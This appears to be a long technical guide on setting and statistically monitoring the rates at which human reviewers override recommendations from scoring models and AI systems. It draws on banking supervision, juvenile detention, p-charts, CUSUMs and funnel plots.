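An organisation can estimate e before launch by running the system in the background. Reviewers decide a set of cases without seeing its recommendations, and a panel of experienced staff then decides the right answer for each case. Comparing the recommendations with the panel's answers gives the system's error rate, and comparing them with the reviewers' decisions shows how often reviewers would have disagreed with the system.

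The rate at which people disagree with hidden recommendations is a poor estimate of the future override rate, because some people change their minds when they see a recommendation. In the data from Berger and colleagues, people's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases, but they overrode its advice in only about 24% after seeing it. A trial with hidden recommendations would have overestimated the override rate by about ten percentage points.

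Seeing a recommendation can also change the kind of mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than those who worked alone, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible. A hidden trial could therefore give the right total number of errors but the wrong balance between upward and downward overrides.

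In a double review, two people decide the same cases independently, which shows how much careful people disagree when no system is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) used three reviewers per case to check 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the debt buyer. It found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

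Their law-student reviewers followed detailed guidelines but still disagreed. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off. Most cases met this requirement, so chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.50. The 8% disagreement is as large as the benefits office's entire override rate, so some overrides in any office are probably ordinary differences of opinion.

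Double review has two other weaknesses. Reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong answer. Detection rates from the exercise are also likely to be too high if reviewers have better conditions than they would at work. The law students spent an average of 14 minutes on each case, while the court's own attorneys had about four.

The most complete method is a pilot in which reviewers see real recommendations and auditors check every case, including the accepted ones. The auditors should re-review the cases blind, so that the recommendations do not influence them too. Suppose a pilot of 1,000 cases finds 100 wrong recommendations, of which reviewers overrode 62, and 900 correct ones, of which they overrode 18. The organisation can then estimate e, d and f from the same people doing the real job.

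The precision of the estimate of d depends on the number of wrong recommendations in the pilot, which may be small even when the pilot is large. If reviewers catch 62 of 100 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 52% to 71%. A pilot of 400 cases might contain only 40 wrong recommendations, and if reviewers caught 25 of them, the interval would run from 47% to 76%. Reviewers may also be more careful because they know about the audit, and a pilot of a few weeks is too short to show the complacency that develops after long use of a reliable system. The organisation can check for this later with seeded test cases.

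A full audit in which three people each spent 14 minutes on 1,000 cases would take about 700 hours. An AI model could do the work more cheaply, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for correcting such a model's results using a sample labelled by people. But the correction works only if the model flags something. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on their company's food-ordering chatbot. The check failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The AI judge behind it had often noted problems, but the pass-or-fail result did not use those notes. An organisation should test an automated auditor on cases with known errors before relying on it for a pilot.

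None of these methods can establish e for cases with no agreed right answer. In sleep medicine, for example, experts often classify the same recording differently. In the experiment in *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), 20% of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, to match the usual rate of disagreement between scorers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) raises the same difficulty with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

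Auditors should put contested cases in a separate category instead of labelling each decision right or wrong. If 5% of cases are contested and reviewers override half of them, those overrides add 2.5 percentage points to the override rate. The organisation should include those points in the expected rate, but it cannot count the overrides as either corrections or mistakes.

### Setting the range and adjusting it for case mix

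The expected rate needs a lower and an upper limit, because e, d and f are all estimates. A computer can find these limits by drawing a value for each from the spread consistent with the pilot data, calculating r, and repeating this thousands of times. For the 1,000-case pilot, the middle 95% of results would run from about 6.3% to 9.7%. Combining the lowest plausible values of e, d and f would make the range too wide, since all three are unlikely to be that low at once. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method, with 10,000 repetitions, to put an interval around an AI classifier's results.

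The organisation can then use the formula to see which problems this range would reveal. If nothing else changed, the rate would reach the lower limit when the detection rate fell to 45%, and the upper limit when the system's error rate rose to about 13%. An office that could not tolerate a detection rate of 50% would have to raise the lower limit and accept more false alarms. Banks and detention services often use customary limits instead, but the same calculation would show which problems those limits can detect. Chance variation in the monthly figures needs a separate allowance.

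A change in case mix can move the override rate outside the expected range even when neither the system nor the reviewers have changed. Suppose 80% of the pilot cases were simple and 20% were complex.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 5% | 30% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 50% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.5% | 10% |
| Expected override rate (r) | 4.5% | 22% |

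The overall rate is 0.80 × 4.5% + 0.20 × 22%, or 8%. If complex cases rise to 40% of the total, the expected rate becomes 11.5%, well above the upper limit. If they fall to 5%, the rate becomes 5.4%, below the lower limit.

The organisation should therefore calculate an expected rate for each type of case and weight these rates by the current month's case mix. The pilot's overall detection rate would not be enough, because it also depends on the mix. In this example it falls from 62% to 56% when complex cases double, although reviewers are as good at each type of case as before. The categories should come from information available before anyone reviews the case, such as the number of income sources. If reviewers decide which cases are complex, they may apply the label to the ones they override.

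The estimates also need updating when the system changes, since a new version may make fewer mistakes and different ones. Changes to the screen can also make an update necessary. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found in two online experiments that the information people received beforehand and the way the screen presented the data affected how well they detected AI errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing fact-checkers the evidence an AI had gathered, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

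A policy change can make correct recommendations wrong. According to Worledge and colleagues, several judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence in debt cases. If they adopt it, a system built on the current reading would start recommending judgments that the court should refuse. The expected override rate would rise on the day of the change, and an unchanged observed rate would suggest that reviewers were still applying the old rule.

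There is no settled rule for how often to repeat the estimates. Langer, Lazar and Baum list retesting after system updates or staff changes among the unsolved problems in checking human oversight. Repeating a full pilot after every update would be impractical for a system that changes monthly. It takes less work to audit a small random sample of both accepted and overridden cases every month, combine the results over several months, and run a larger audit when the system, the screen or the policy changes substantially.

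## Limits set in banking, detention and prisons, and the rates found in practice

EU supervisors expect a bank to set a maximum override rate for each of its credit risk models, but let the bank choose the figure. US supervisors gave similar advice in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026. Detention centres and prisons have less reason to copy the banks than it may seem, because too much caution loses a bank money but can keep a young person in detention unnecessarily.

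### The European rule for banks

Many banks use their own statistical models to estimate the risk of their loans, and these estimates help determine how much capital the banks must hold against losses. A typical model grades each borrower by probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. A credit analyst can then change the grade.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) issues guidance for EU banks. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank's policies should state the maximum acceptable override rate for each model. The bank should regularly monitor the rate and the reasons for overrides, take "adequate measures" if the rate exceeds the maximum, and improve the model if analysts override it often. The paragraphs on overrides give no figure for the maximum and do not recommend setting a minimum.

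Banks should set and monitor these rates for each calibration segment. A calibration segment is a part of the portfolio, such as loans in another country, whose estimates the bank adjusts separately because its risk is different. Suppose a bank allows overrides for up to 10% of borrowers. In its home market, analysts override 36 of 900 grades, or 4%. In a country it has just entered, they override 24 of 100, or 24%. The combined rate of 6% is within the limit, but the model is probably a poor fit for the new country.

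The EBA also says banks should monitor when analysts override an input to the model, as well as when they override the grade it produces. In Kansas, by contrast, a worker who ticks a different box on the detention form appears to have followed the form's recommendation, so the change is not counted as an override. A bank may therefore have a higher override rate than another organisation even if their staff behave in the same way. Routine updates are separate from overrides, since the EBA expects banks to enter new information about a borrower promptly.

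Some overrides are necessary because a model has to follow a general rule. Banks set a maximum period for recovering money from a defaulted loan, and their models must count any later recovery as zero. If a bank still holds a building as security when the period ends, an analyst can override the estimate to account for the building.

### Comparing the model before and after overrides

The EBA expects banks to check regularly how well a model performs before and after overrides. In an invented example, a model sorts 3,500 small firms into two grades, and analysts move 500 of them from the riskier grade to the safer one. A year later, the bank counts the defaults.

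| Grade | Before overrides: firms | Defaults | Default rate | After overrides: firms | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |
| Riskier | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | 1,500 | 50 | 3.3% |

The model had separated the firms well, with twice the default rate in the riskier grade. After the overrides, the two grades were almost equally risky. Of the 500 firms that analysts moved, 30 (6%) defaulted, so the analysts had chosen firms that were worse than average for their original grade. When overrides significantly reduce a model's predictive power like this, the EBA expects the bank to make sure that staff apply them correctly.

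The bank also has to find out who made the changes. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which a bank quoted in a question to the EBA, requires banks to analyse how overridden loans perform and to break the results down by the person responsible. The bank would have a different problem if one analyst had moved 400 of the 500 firms than if 40 analysts had each moved a dozen.

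Poor overrides also affect borrowers whose grades nobody changed. Banks calibrate their models by matching the estimate for each grade to the default rate observed over many years, and the EBA says they should do so after taking overrides into account. If the example year were typical, the bank would have to raise its estimate for the safer grade from 2% to 3%, including for the 1,500 firms that the model had placed there correctly. Leaving the estimate at 2% would be worse, because it would understate the grade's overall risk.

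The bank that asked the question objected that this is impossible for a new model, because nobody has overridden it yet and analysts made the old overrides to correct the old model's weaknesses. The EBA replied that banks should generally rely on the grades they actually assigned in the past. If those grades are missing or no longer suitable, the bank should treat this as a deficiency in its data, adjust for it where possible and add a safety margin to its estimates. It should reassess the margin at the next annual review. The bank's objection still applies to monitoring, because the override rate for an old model is a poor guide to how often analysts will override its replacement.

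### Why only some overrides have a limit on size

The EBA wants banks to limit how far an override can lower an estimate of risk, but not how far it can raise one. For example, a bank might let analysts raise a borrower's credit grade by only one step but lower it by any number.

This difference exists mainly because banks have an incentive to lower their risk estimates. A lower estimate usually means that the bank needs less capital, and it may also let a loan officer approve a loan for a customer they want to keep. The capital saving is largest among good borrowers because, as the EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) notes, capital requirements rise most steeply where the probability of default is low. Raising an estimate costs the bank money, so its staff have little incentive to do it without good cause. The limit also fits the wider aim of the 2017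 guidelines, which was to reduce differences in banks' capital that did not reflect differences in risk.

Conservative overrides can still do harm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks in the US, warned in its guidance that conservatism could discourage a bank from improving its model, and that too much of it could lead staff to discount the model's results. If analysts raise the risk grade of every restaurant because they distrust how the model treats restaurants, the bank will be safe from that error but will have no pressing reason to correct it. Restaurants that deserved a better grade may also pay more for their loans or fail to get them.

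The EBA's maximum override rate gives some protection against this. The paragraph on maximum rates makes no exception for conservative overrides, so they appear to count towards the maximum even though their size has no limit. A bank whose analysts raised the grade of every restaurant could therefore exceed its maximum and have to act.

### Proposals for revision in 2026

The EBA's 2026 discussion paper does not propose to change these rules. It suggests combining the guidelines on credit risk models into a single text to remove duplication, without significantly changing the content. It also raises the possibility of using overrides to reflect environmental and social risks, and repeats that overrides should be used conservatively. The EBA described its ideas as very preliminary and asked for comments by 10 May 2026.

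The paper does identify a gap for models that give every borrower an individual probability of default instead of a grade. Analysts normally override a grade by "notching", or moving the borrower up or down the scale, but these models have no notches. A change from 2.1% to 2.0% might be an override or a rounding difference, so a bank would need to set a minimum size of change before it could calculate an override rate. The EBA asked which requirements should apply to overrides of these models, which made up less than 10% of probability-of-default models in its 2020 benchmarking exercise.

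The EBA's separate revision of its rules on supervisory approval of model changes may affect banks that change their override policies. Slides on the new rules by the consultancy iason (2026) include changes to the methods for overriding inputs and outputs. A bank that plans to give its analysts more freedom to override should therefore check whether it must first notify its supervisor or get approval.

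### What US supervisors used to ask for

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told banks to create a policy on maximum override rates and monitor them closely. OCC examiners had found excessive overrides at some banks, and the agency was concerned that a bank with too many was not really using its scoring model. Like the EBA, the OCC did not set a maximum rate. It said the same rate could be reasonable or excessive depending on the loan product, whether the model made the decision or only informed it, and how far the bank had moved from human judgement to automated scoring. A bank introducing a new system could exceed its usual maximum until staff gained confidence in the system, but it was supposed to phase out overrides it could not show to be effective.

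The OCC recommended a separate rate for each direction of override. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off score whom the bank declines, and the low-side rate is the share below the cut-off whom it approves. These correspond to upward and downward overrides, and each rate's denominator includes only the applicants who could be overridden in that direction.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank with a cut-off score of 210. The bank declines 30 of the 600 who score above it, a high-side override rate of 5%, and approves 75 of the other 400, a low-side rate of 19%. The combined rate is 10.5%, which doesn't show that staff are almost four times as likely to overrule a recommendation to decline as one to approve.

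Some banks used a band of scores, say 190 to 210, instead of a single cut-off. They sent every applicant in the band to an analyst and left these applicants out of the override rate. If 60 of the 75 approvals in the example came from 100 applicants in the band, leaving them out would reduce the low-side rate from 19% to 5%. The OCC considered this exclusion inappropriate and told banks to count from the top of the band. One could reasonably treat these applicants as referrals and leave them out, but a bank could then lower its override rate just by widening the band. A bank that leaves them out should at least publish how many there are and how many it approves.

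The 1997 bulletin also divided overrides by reason:

- Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has set for certain applications.
- Informational overrides rely on something the model does not include, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank.
- Intuitive overrides rely on a "gut feeling".

This separates individual judgement from rules set by management, which may also lie behind Sedgwick County's overrides for firearms.

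In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on models (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). The guidance described overrides as a sign that a model was not working as intended or had limitations. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved results, that was "often a sign" that the model needed revision.

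The 2011 guidance and the EBA's guidelines deal with opposite results of the same test. If overrides improve a model's results, the analysts know something that the model should include, and the bank should change the model. If they worsen the results, the bank should change how its analysts use overrides. A maximum rate cannot show which change a bank needs, because either result can occur at an override rate of 12%.

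### The unwritten 10% rule

The OCC's 1997 bulletin set no maximum override rate, but lenders came to believe that the agency had one. In *Question & Answer* (1999), in the trade publication Compliance Action, a reader asked whether examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The editors replied that this was "the word on the street", at least for the OCC, but that it was not in the examination procedures and could change quickly. They suggested that lenders start an audit at 5% or even less, and look for branches or individual loan officers with unusual patterns.

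The 1997 bulletin told examiners to look closely at overrides when checking compliance with fair lending law. For example, they might compare white applicants whom a bank had approved despite low scores with Black applicants whom it had declined at similar scores. If the declined applicants were equally well qualified, the bank may have treated them unlawfully. A bank with an override rate of 2% could fail this comparison, so keeping the rate below 10% did not ensure compliance.

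### What replaced the US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies issued new guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the OCC's version of the 2011 guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions overlays but not overrides. Overlays are adjustments that a bank makes to a model's results, often for a whole group of loans at once. The text's closest equivalent to the old advice is its general guidance on monitoring. Banks may need to adjust or rebuild a model when its results stay outside the thresholds they have set, and banks can learn from the people who use the model. An override log is an obvious source of that feedback.

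The guidance is not enforceable either. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A US bank could therefore drop its maximum override rate without going against the guidance, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still apply to its staff's decisions.

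The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their own risk management for these systems, and the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance covers other AI models, but not software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it. It therefore gives no advice on overrides to a bank whose staff review loan decisions drafted by a chatbot or the output of a fixed checklist.

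Some of the old advice survived for a time at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third of the agencies, which gave its examiners nearly the same instruction as the 1997 bulletin. It told them to expect a bank's management to review reports on scoring models, "including the performance of overrides" (FDIC, 2024).

### Detention and prisons need a floor as well

Prisons use points forms, much like the Kansas detention form, to decide how closely to guard each prisoner. The arguments for a ceiling on overrides apply to prisons and detention centres too. People with similar records should be treated similarly, and a form can't ensure this if staff often set it aside. But the EBA's leniency towards conservative overrides would be a mistake in either setting.

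In detention, the override that seems cautious locks someone up or moves them to a stricter unit. The harm falls on that person rather than the organisation, and staff may fear blame for a release that goes wrong more than for an unnecessary detention. Detention services therefore lack the incentive that makes conservative overrides fairly safe in a bank. All 70 of Sedgwick County's overrides in 2021 were upward, so a rule that limited only downward overrides would not have applied to any of them. A detention service should set a limit specifically for upward overrides.

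A floor is useful because an override rate can also be too low for the number of mistakes the form makes. Suppose a prison service classifies 1,000 people a year, and a sample of blind re-reviews suggests that the form misclassifies 5% of them, or 50 people. If staff override ten recommendations, they correct at most ten of those mistakes, a detection rate of 20%. To catch half the mistakes, they would have to override at least 25 recommendations, or 2.5%.

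More generally, the override rate cannot be lower than the form's error rate multiplied by the detection rate that the service wants:

minimum override rate = e × minimum acceptable detection rate

The same information helps to set a ceiling. If staff override 150 of the 1,000 recommendations and only 50 were wrong, at least 100 of the overrides changed a correct recommendation. A service needs only an estimate of the error rate to set these limits, so it can use them before it has measured how well its staff review cases. Staying within the limits does not show that staff review cases well, because all 25 overrides could be mistakes. The floor will also be too high if the service adopts a more accurate form without recalculating the floor.

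Banks have less need of a floor on overrides because defaults eventually reveal many of the cases in which a model wrongly approved a borrower and the analyst agreed. A youth whom a centre detains unnecessarily has no chance to show that he would have returned for his hearing, so disagreement from staff is one of the few signs that a form is too severe. A centre that hears none should find out why. Banks also don't learn whether the applicants they decline would have repaid, so a floor on low-side overrides might be useful to them as well.

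### Rates found in practice

The rates that organisations and researchers have published differ widely, and so do the methods behind them.

| Decision | Period | Denominator | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of further domestic violence in Spain (VioGén) | Uncertain, possibly 2014 or earlier | Risk scores given to police | About 5% | The New York Times, The Markup and BBC |
| Juvenile detention in Sedgwick County, Kansas | 2021 | 623 assessments that staff were free to change | 11.2% | Calculated from Sedgwick County's figures |
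| Juvenile detention across Kansas | 2017–2023 | 1,303 youths released before their hearing | 8% to 14% | Crime and Justice Institute |
| AI advice in experiments, including skin cancer diagnosis and detection of fake reviews | Published in 2026 | All cases in ten pooled datasets | About 24% | Calculated from Berger and colleagues' figures |

The two Kansas rates are not comparable because the statewide rate leaves out overrides into detention. The experimental rate is the only one for which researchers also knew the right answers, but it comes from the setting least like a workplace, since many participants were untrained volunteers.

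Rules about who may override a system can affect its published override rate as much as the system's quality does. Including the offices whose managers prohibited overrides would lower a national rate for Poland's profiling of jobseekers, so another country's employment service would learn little from copying that rate.

An override rate from one kind of system can look alarming in another, as medication alerts show. Prescribing software usually interrupts a doctor only when it detects a possible problem. Suppose it raises 60 alerts for 1,000 prescriptions and doctors dismiss 54 of them. The override rate is 90%, because it counts only the alerts, each of which is a recommendation to reconsider. Doctors have disagreed with the software over only 5.4% of prescriptions. VioGén gives a score in every case, so its rate includes all the easy cases in which nobody would expect an override. Neither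 the 90% nor the 5.4% shows whether doctors are right to dismiss the alerts.

### Whether a figure can be borrowed

Lenders thought the unwritten 10% rule applied to everyone, so it can serve as a test. Sedgwick County would pass with the 8% rate it calculated from all its assessments, but fail with the 11% rate that excludes mandatory detentions. VioGén would pass easily, whether or not officers were checking its scores. The participants in the experiments would rightly fail, because their overrides added more errors than they removed.

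The rule also works badly when systems differ in accuracy. Suppose one system chooses between two outcomes and is wrong 2% of the time, and its reviewers override 80% of its mistakes and 1% of its correct recommendations. Their override rate is 2.6%. They could override more than 8% of correct recommendations without exceeding the 10% limit, and the share of wrong final decisions would rise from 1.4% to 8.8%.

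A second office uses a system that is wrong 25% of the time. Its reviewers override 60% of the system's mistakes and 4% of its correct recommendations, so their override rate is 18%. If managers required a rate below 10% and reviewers met it by letting more mistakes through, they would catch less than 28% of the mistakes, and wrong final decisions would rise from 13% to more than 21%. Managers using the same limit at the first office would not detect its decline.

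There is still a case for a common benchmark. An organisation that sets its own maximum can choose one just above its current rate, and the EBA's guidelines give no figure that would prevent this. An outside figure is harder to adjust to suit the result. It also gives a small organisation a starting point if it lacks the data to estimate its own expected rate. If ten similar lenders use the same model and one overrides it four times as often as the rest, that lender should be able to explain why, even if it is within its own limit.

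The last argument is the strongest, but it depends on the lenders being similar. The 1997 bulletin described a shared reference point for banks that bought the same scoring model, whose manual gave a reasonable level of overrides. The supplier of a newer system could offer the same by publishing its customers' override rates, if they all used the same version, counted overrides the same way and reported each direction separately. The supplier would also have to describe each customer's mix of cases, since a lender with more self-employed applicants may have good reason to override more often.

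A figure from another sector is useful only as a reason to ask questions. Compliance Action used its 5% to decide when a lender should look at its branches and loan officers, and a new organisation could use a borrowed figure the same way until it finishes its own pilot. The organisation should not punish staff for exceeding that figure, because staff can get below it by accepting recommendations they believe are wrong.

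## Telling a real change from chance

Sedgwick County's override rate was 18% in July 2021, compared with 11% for the whole year. But only 50 recommendations that month were open to override, and staff overrode nine of them. With so few cases, they would have had to override 13, or 26%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Statistical limits show how far a rate can move by chance alone, but people still have to judge whether a larger movement matters.

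### The control chart for proportions

Factories use a control chart for proportions, or p-chart, to check whether the share of defective items has changed. The same chart works for overrides. It has a centre line at the expected rate and a limit on each side, and a month whose rate falls outside the limits is a signal.

The limits usually lie three standard errors from the centre line. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the expected rate when only chance is at work:

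standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases reviewed. The benefits office expects a rate of 8%, which it worked out from the system's error rate and its reviewers' skill. If it reviews 400 cases a month, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400), or 1.36 percentage points. Three standard errors are 4.07 points, so the limits are about 3.9% and 12.1%. The office expects 32 overrides a month, and 15 or fewer, or 49 or more, would be a signal.

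If nothing has changed, a false signal will occur in about 0.25% of months, or once in 33 years. Keeping false signals this rare means the chart misses smaller changes. If the true rate halves to 4%, there is a 46% chance of a signal each month, so the office will usually find out within two or three months. If the true rate falls to 6%, the monthly chance is only 3%, and the average wait is nearly three years.

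These limits assume that 8% is the right centre line, but the office's 1,000-case pilot only narrowed the expected rate to between about 6.3% and 9.7%. Accounting for both that uncertainty and chance variation from month to month would widen the limits to about 3.2% and 12.8% until further audits improve the estimate.

A single month or year makes a poor centre line. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS set each hospital trust a target for reducing MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, based on its cases in 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before, 23 in the baseline year, and 40, 41 and 38 in the next three years. It missed its target in three of four years, partly because its baseline happened to be low.

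### How many cases a lower limit needs

For a reviewer with 50 cases a month, the standard error is 3.8 points and the limits are −3.5% and 19.5%. Ten or more overrides would be a signal. Because the lower limit is negative, even zero overrides would not be one.

A reviewer whose true override rate is 8% has a 1.5% chance (0.92 to the power of 50) of overriding nothing in a month of 50 cases. In an office with 40 such reviewers, all checking properly, at least one will override nothing in nearly half of all months. One month without overrides therefore cannot show that someone has stopped checking.

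The lower limit is above zero only when

n > 9(1 − p) ÷ p

For an expected rate of 8%, this is 9 × 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 103.5, so the reviewer needs 104 cases, or just over two months' work.

The three-standard-error rule is only approximate for small numbers, because it treats the spread of possible results as a symmetrical bell curve. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a software manual, describes an alternative that sets limits from a chosen probability. On a bell curve, the chance of a result more than three standard errors from the average is 0.135% on each side. If the office accepts that chance of a false signal on each side, no overrides in 80 cases is enough for a signal. At the upper end, the usual rule gives too many false signals. The chance of ten or more overrides in 50 cases is about 0.56%, four times the bell curve figure.

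A decline in overrides is easiest to detect when they stop completely. For an 80% chance of signaling a smaller decline, the chart needs about 600 cases if the override rate falls to 4%, and about 2,600 if it falls to 6%. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a month takes a year to reach 600. A manager who cannot wait that long needs other evidence, such as seeded test cases.

### Detecting a slow decline with a CUSUM

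A monthly chart judges each month separately, so several slightly low months in a row may never produce a signal. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence case by case. It compares two explanations, here that the override rate is still 8% and that it has fallen to 4%. Each case's score is the natural logarithm of its probability under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first:

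override: ln(0.04 ÷ 0.08) = −0.693

acceptance: ln(0.96 ÷ 0.92) = +0.043

The total starts at zero and never falls below it. With a threshold of 4, about 94 acceptances in a row produce a signal. An override cancels about 16 acceptances. When the true override rate is 8%, the scores average −0.016 per case, so the total stays near zero. At 4%, they average +0.013, so the total climbs.

Without the floor at zero, good past performance would hide a later decline. After 1,000 cases at 8%, the total would be around −16. If the rate then fell to 4%, the total would take about 1,550 cases to reach the threshold, compared with about 250 with the floor.

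Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show the same problem in simulations of surgical deaths. They compared a CUSUM with a popular chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths and has no floor. In one scenario, patients had a 10% risk of death, but six in a row died just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation and the other chart in 32%.

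A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table gives approximate averages for the 8%-to-4% chart.

| Threshold | Acceptances in a row needed | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a fall to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71 | 1,300 | 170 |
| 4 | 94 | 4,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 118 | 11,000 | 320 |
| 6 | 141 | 31,000 | 400 |

For the whole office, which handles 400 cases a month, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every ten months, and a threshold of 6 about every six and a half years. The higher threshold is probably the better choice there because it delays detection by only 150 cases, or 11 days. For a reviewer with 50 cases a month, the same 150 cases take three months, which makes a threshold of 4 more attractive.

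The CUSUM's advantage is greatest for small declines. With a threshold of 6, it would take about 1,600 cases on average, or four months, to detect a fall to 6%, while the monthly chart would take nearly three years. But the CUSUM has more false alarms than the monthly chart, which averages one every 33 years.

An office should not copy a threshold from elsewhere, because the false-alarm rate a threshold gives depends on the expected rate of the event being monitored. To get about 1,300 patients between false alarms, Steiner and Woodall needed a threshold of 1.7 when the expected death rate was 1%, 2.9 when it was 5% and 3.4 when it was 10%. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tested more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that a change in the mix of patients can also considerably alter the number of false alarms.

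The scores can also reflect the difficulty of each case. Steiner and Woodall recommend giving each case its own expected probability and testing for a fixed change in the odds. In the benefits office, reviewers should override about 4.5% of simple cases and 22% of complex ones. A fall from 8% to 4% cuts the odds of an override by about half. With the same cut for both types, accepting a simple recommendation scores +0.02 and accepting a complex one scores +0.12. Accepting a complex recommendation is stronger evidence of a decline because a careful reviewer would be more likely to override it.

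This CUSUM detects only falls in the override rate. To detect rises, the office needs a second CUSUM. One that compares 8% with 16%, for example, adds 0.693 for each override and subtracts 0.091 for each acceptance. After a signal, the office normally investigates and restarts the chart at zero.

Health regulators have used CUSUMs to find failing hospitals. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied one to stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, with a threshold of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. The CUSUM crossed the alert threshold in July–September 2007 and the alarm threshold in January–March 2008. Other outcomes had also been producing signals since mid-2007, which the trust repeatedly attributed to data coding problems. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality.

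### Comparing teams with a funnel plot

A funnel plot compares many teams over the same period. Each team is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its override rate on the vertical axis. The limits use the same formula as the p-chart's and narrow as the number of cases grows, forming a funnel.

| Cases | Lower limit | Upper limit | Overrides that give a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
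| 50 | None | 19.5% | 10 or more |
| 150 | 1.4% | 14.6% | 2 or fewer, 22 or more |
| 400 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 15 or fewer, 49 or more |
| 1,600 | 6.0% | 10.0% | 95 or fewer, 161 or more |
| 40,000 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 3,037 or fewer, 3,363 or more |

A league table would rank a team with nine overrides in 50 cases (18%) above one with 168 in 1,600 (10.5%). On the funnel plot, only the second team's rate is outside the limits.

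Teams with harder cases should override more often. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe the usual adjustment for hospital deaths. For overrides, an analyst adds up the expected probability of an override for each of a team's cases, which gives the team's expected number, and then calculates

adjusted rate = (actual overrides ÷ expected overrides) × overall rate

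In this example, each of three teams has 400 cases and the overall rate is 8%.

| Share of complex cases | Expected overrides | Actual overrides | Unadjusted rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 50 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 46 | 50 | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 21.5 | 40 | 10.0% | 14.9% |

Without the adjustment, both teams with 50 overrides would give a signal. With it, the team with 40% complex cases is close to normal, while the team with 5% complex cases is above the upper limit of 12.1%.

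A funnel plot compares each team with the others, so it can miss a team that has changed. For example, a team whose override rate falls from 12% to the overall average of 8% will look normal on the plot. Spiegelhalter and colleagues therefore also compare each hospital with its own past. That comparison alone would miss a reviewer who has always overridden too little, so an office should use both.

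### Testing many reviewers at once

Suppose an office flags any reviewer whose monthly override rate would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. If it has 40 reviewers and all are working as expected, it will flag two of them a month on average, and at least one in 87% of months. If each flag leads to a conversation, the office will hold about 24 a year with people who have done nothing unusual.

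Published ratings can have the same problem. Spiegelhalter and colleagues discuss HealthGrades, a US company that gave hospitals one star or five if their results fell outside the range that chance would produce 90% of the time. It reported that each of these two groups contained 10% to 15% of hospitals. Chance alone would put 5% in each, so between a third and a half of the hospitals in these groups probably got their rating by luck.

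The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 reviewers, the office would flag someone only if their result had a probability of 0.125% or less. This keeps the chance of any false flag in a month to about 5%, but Pavlou and colleagues warn that with many units the correction misses too many real outliers.

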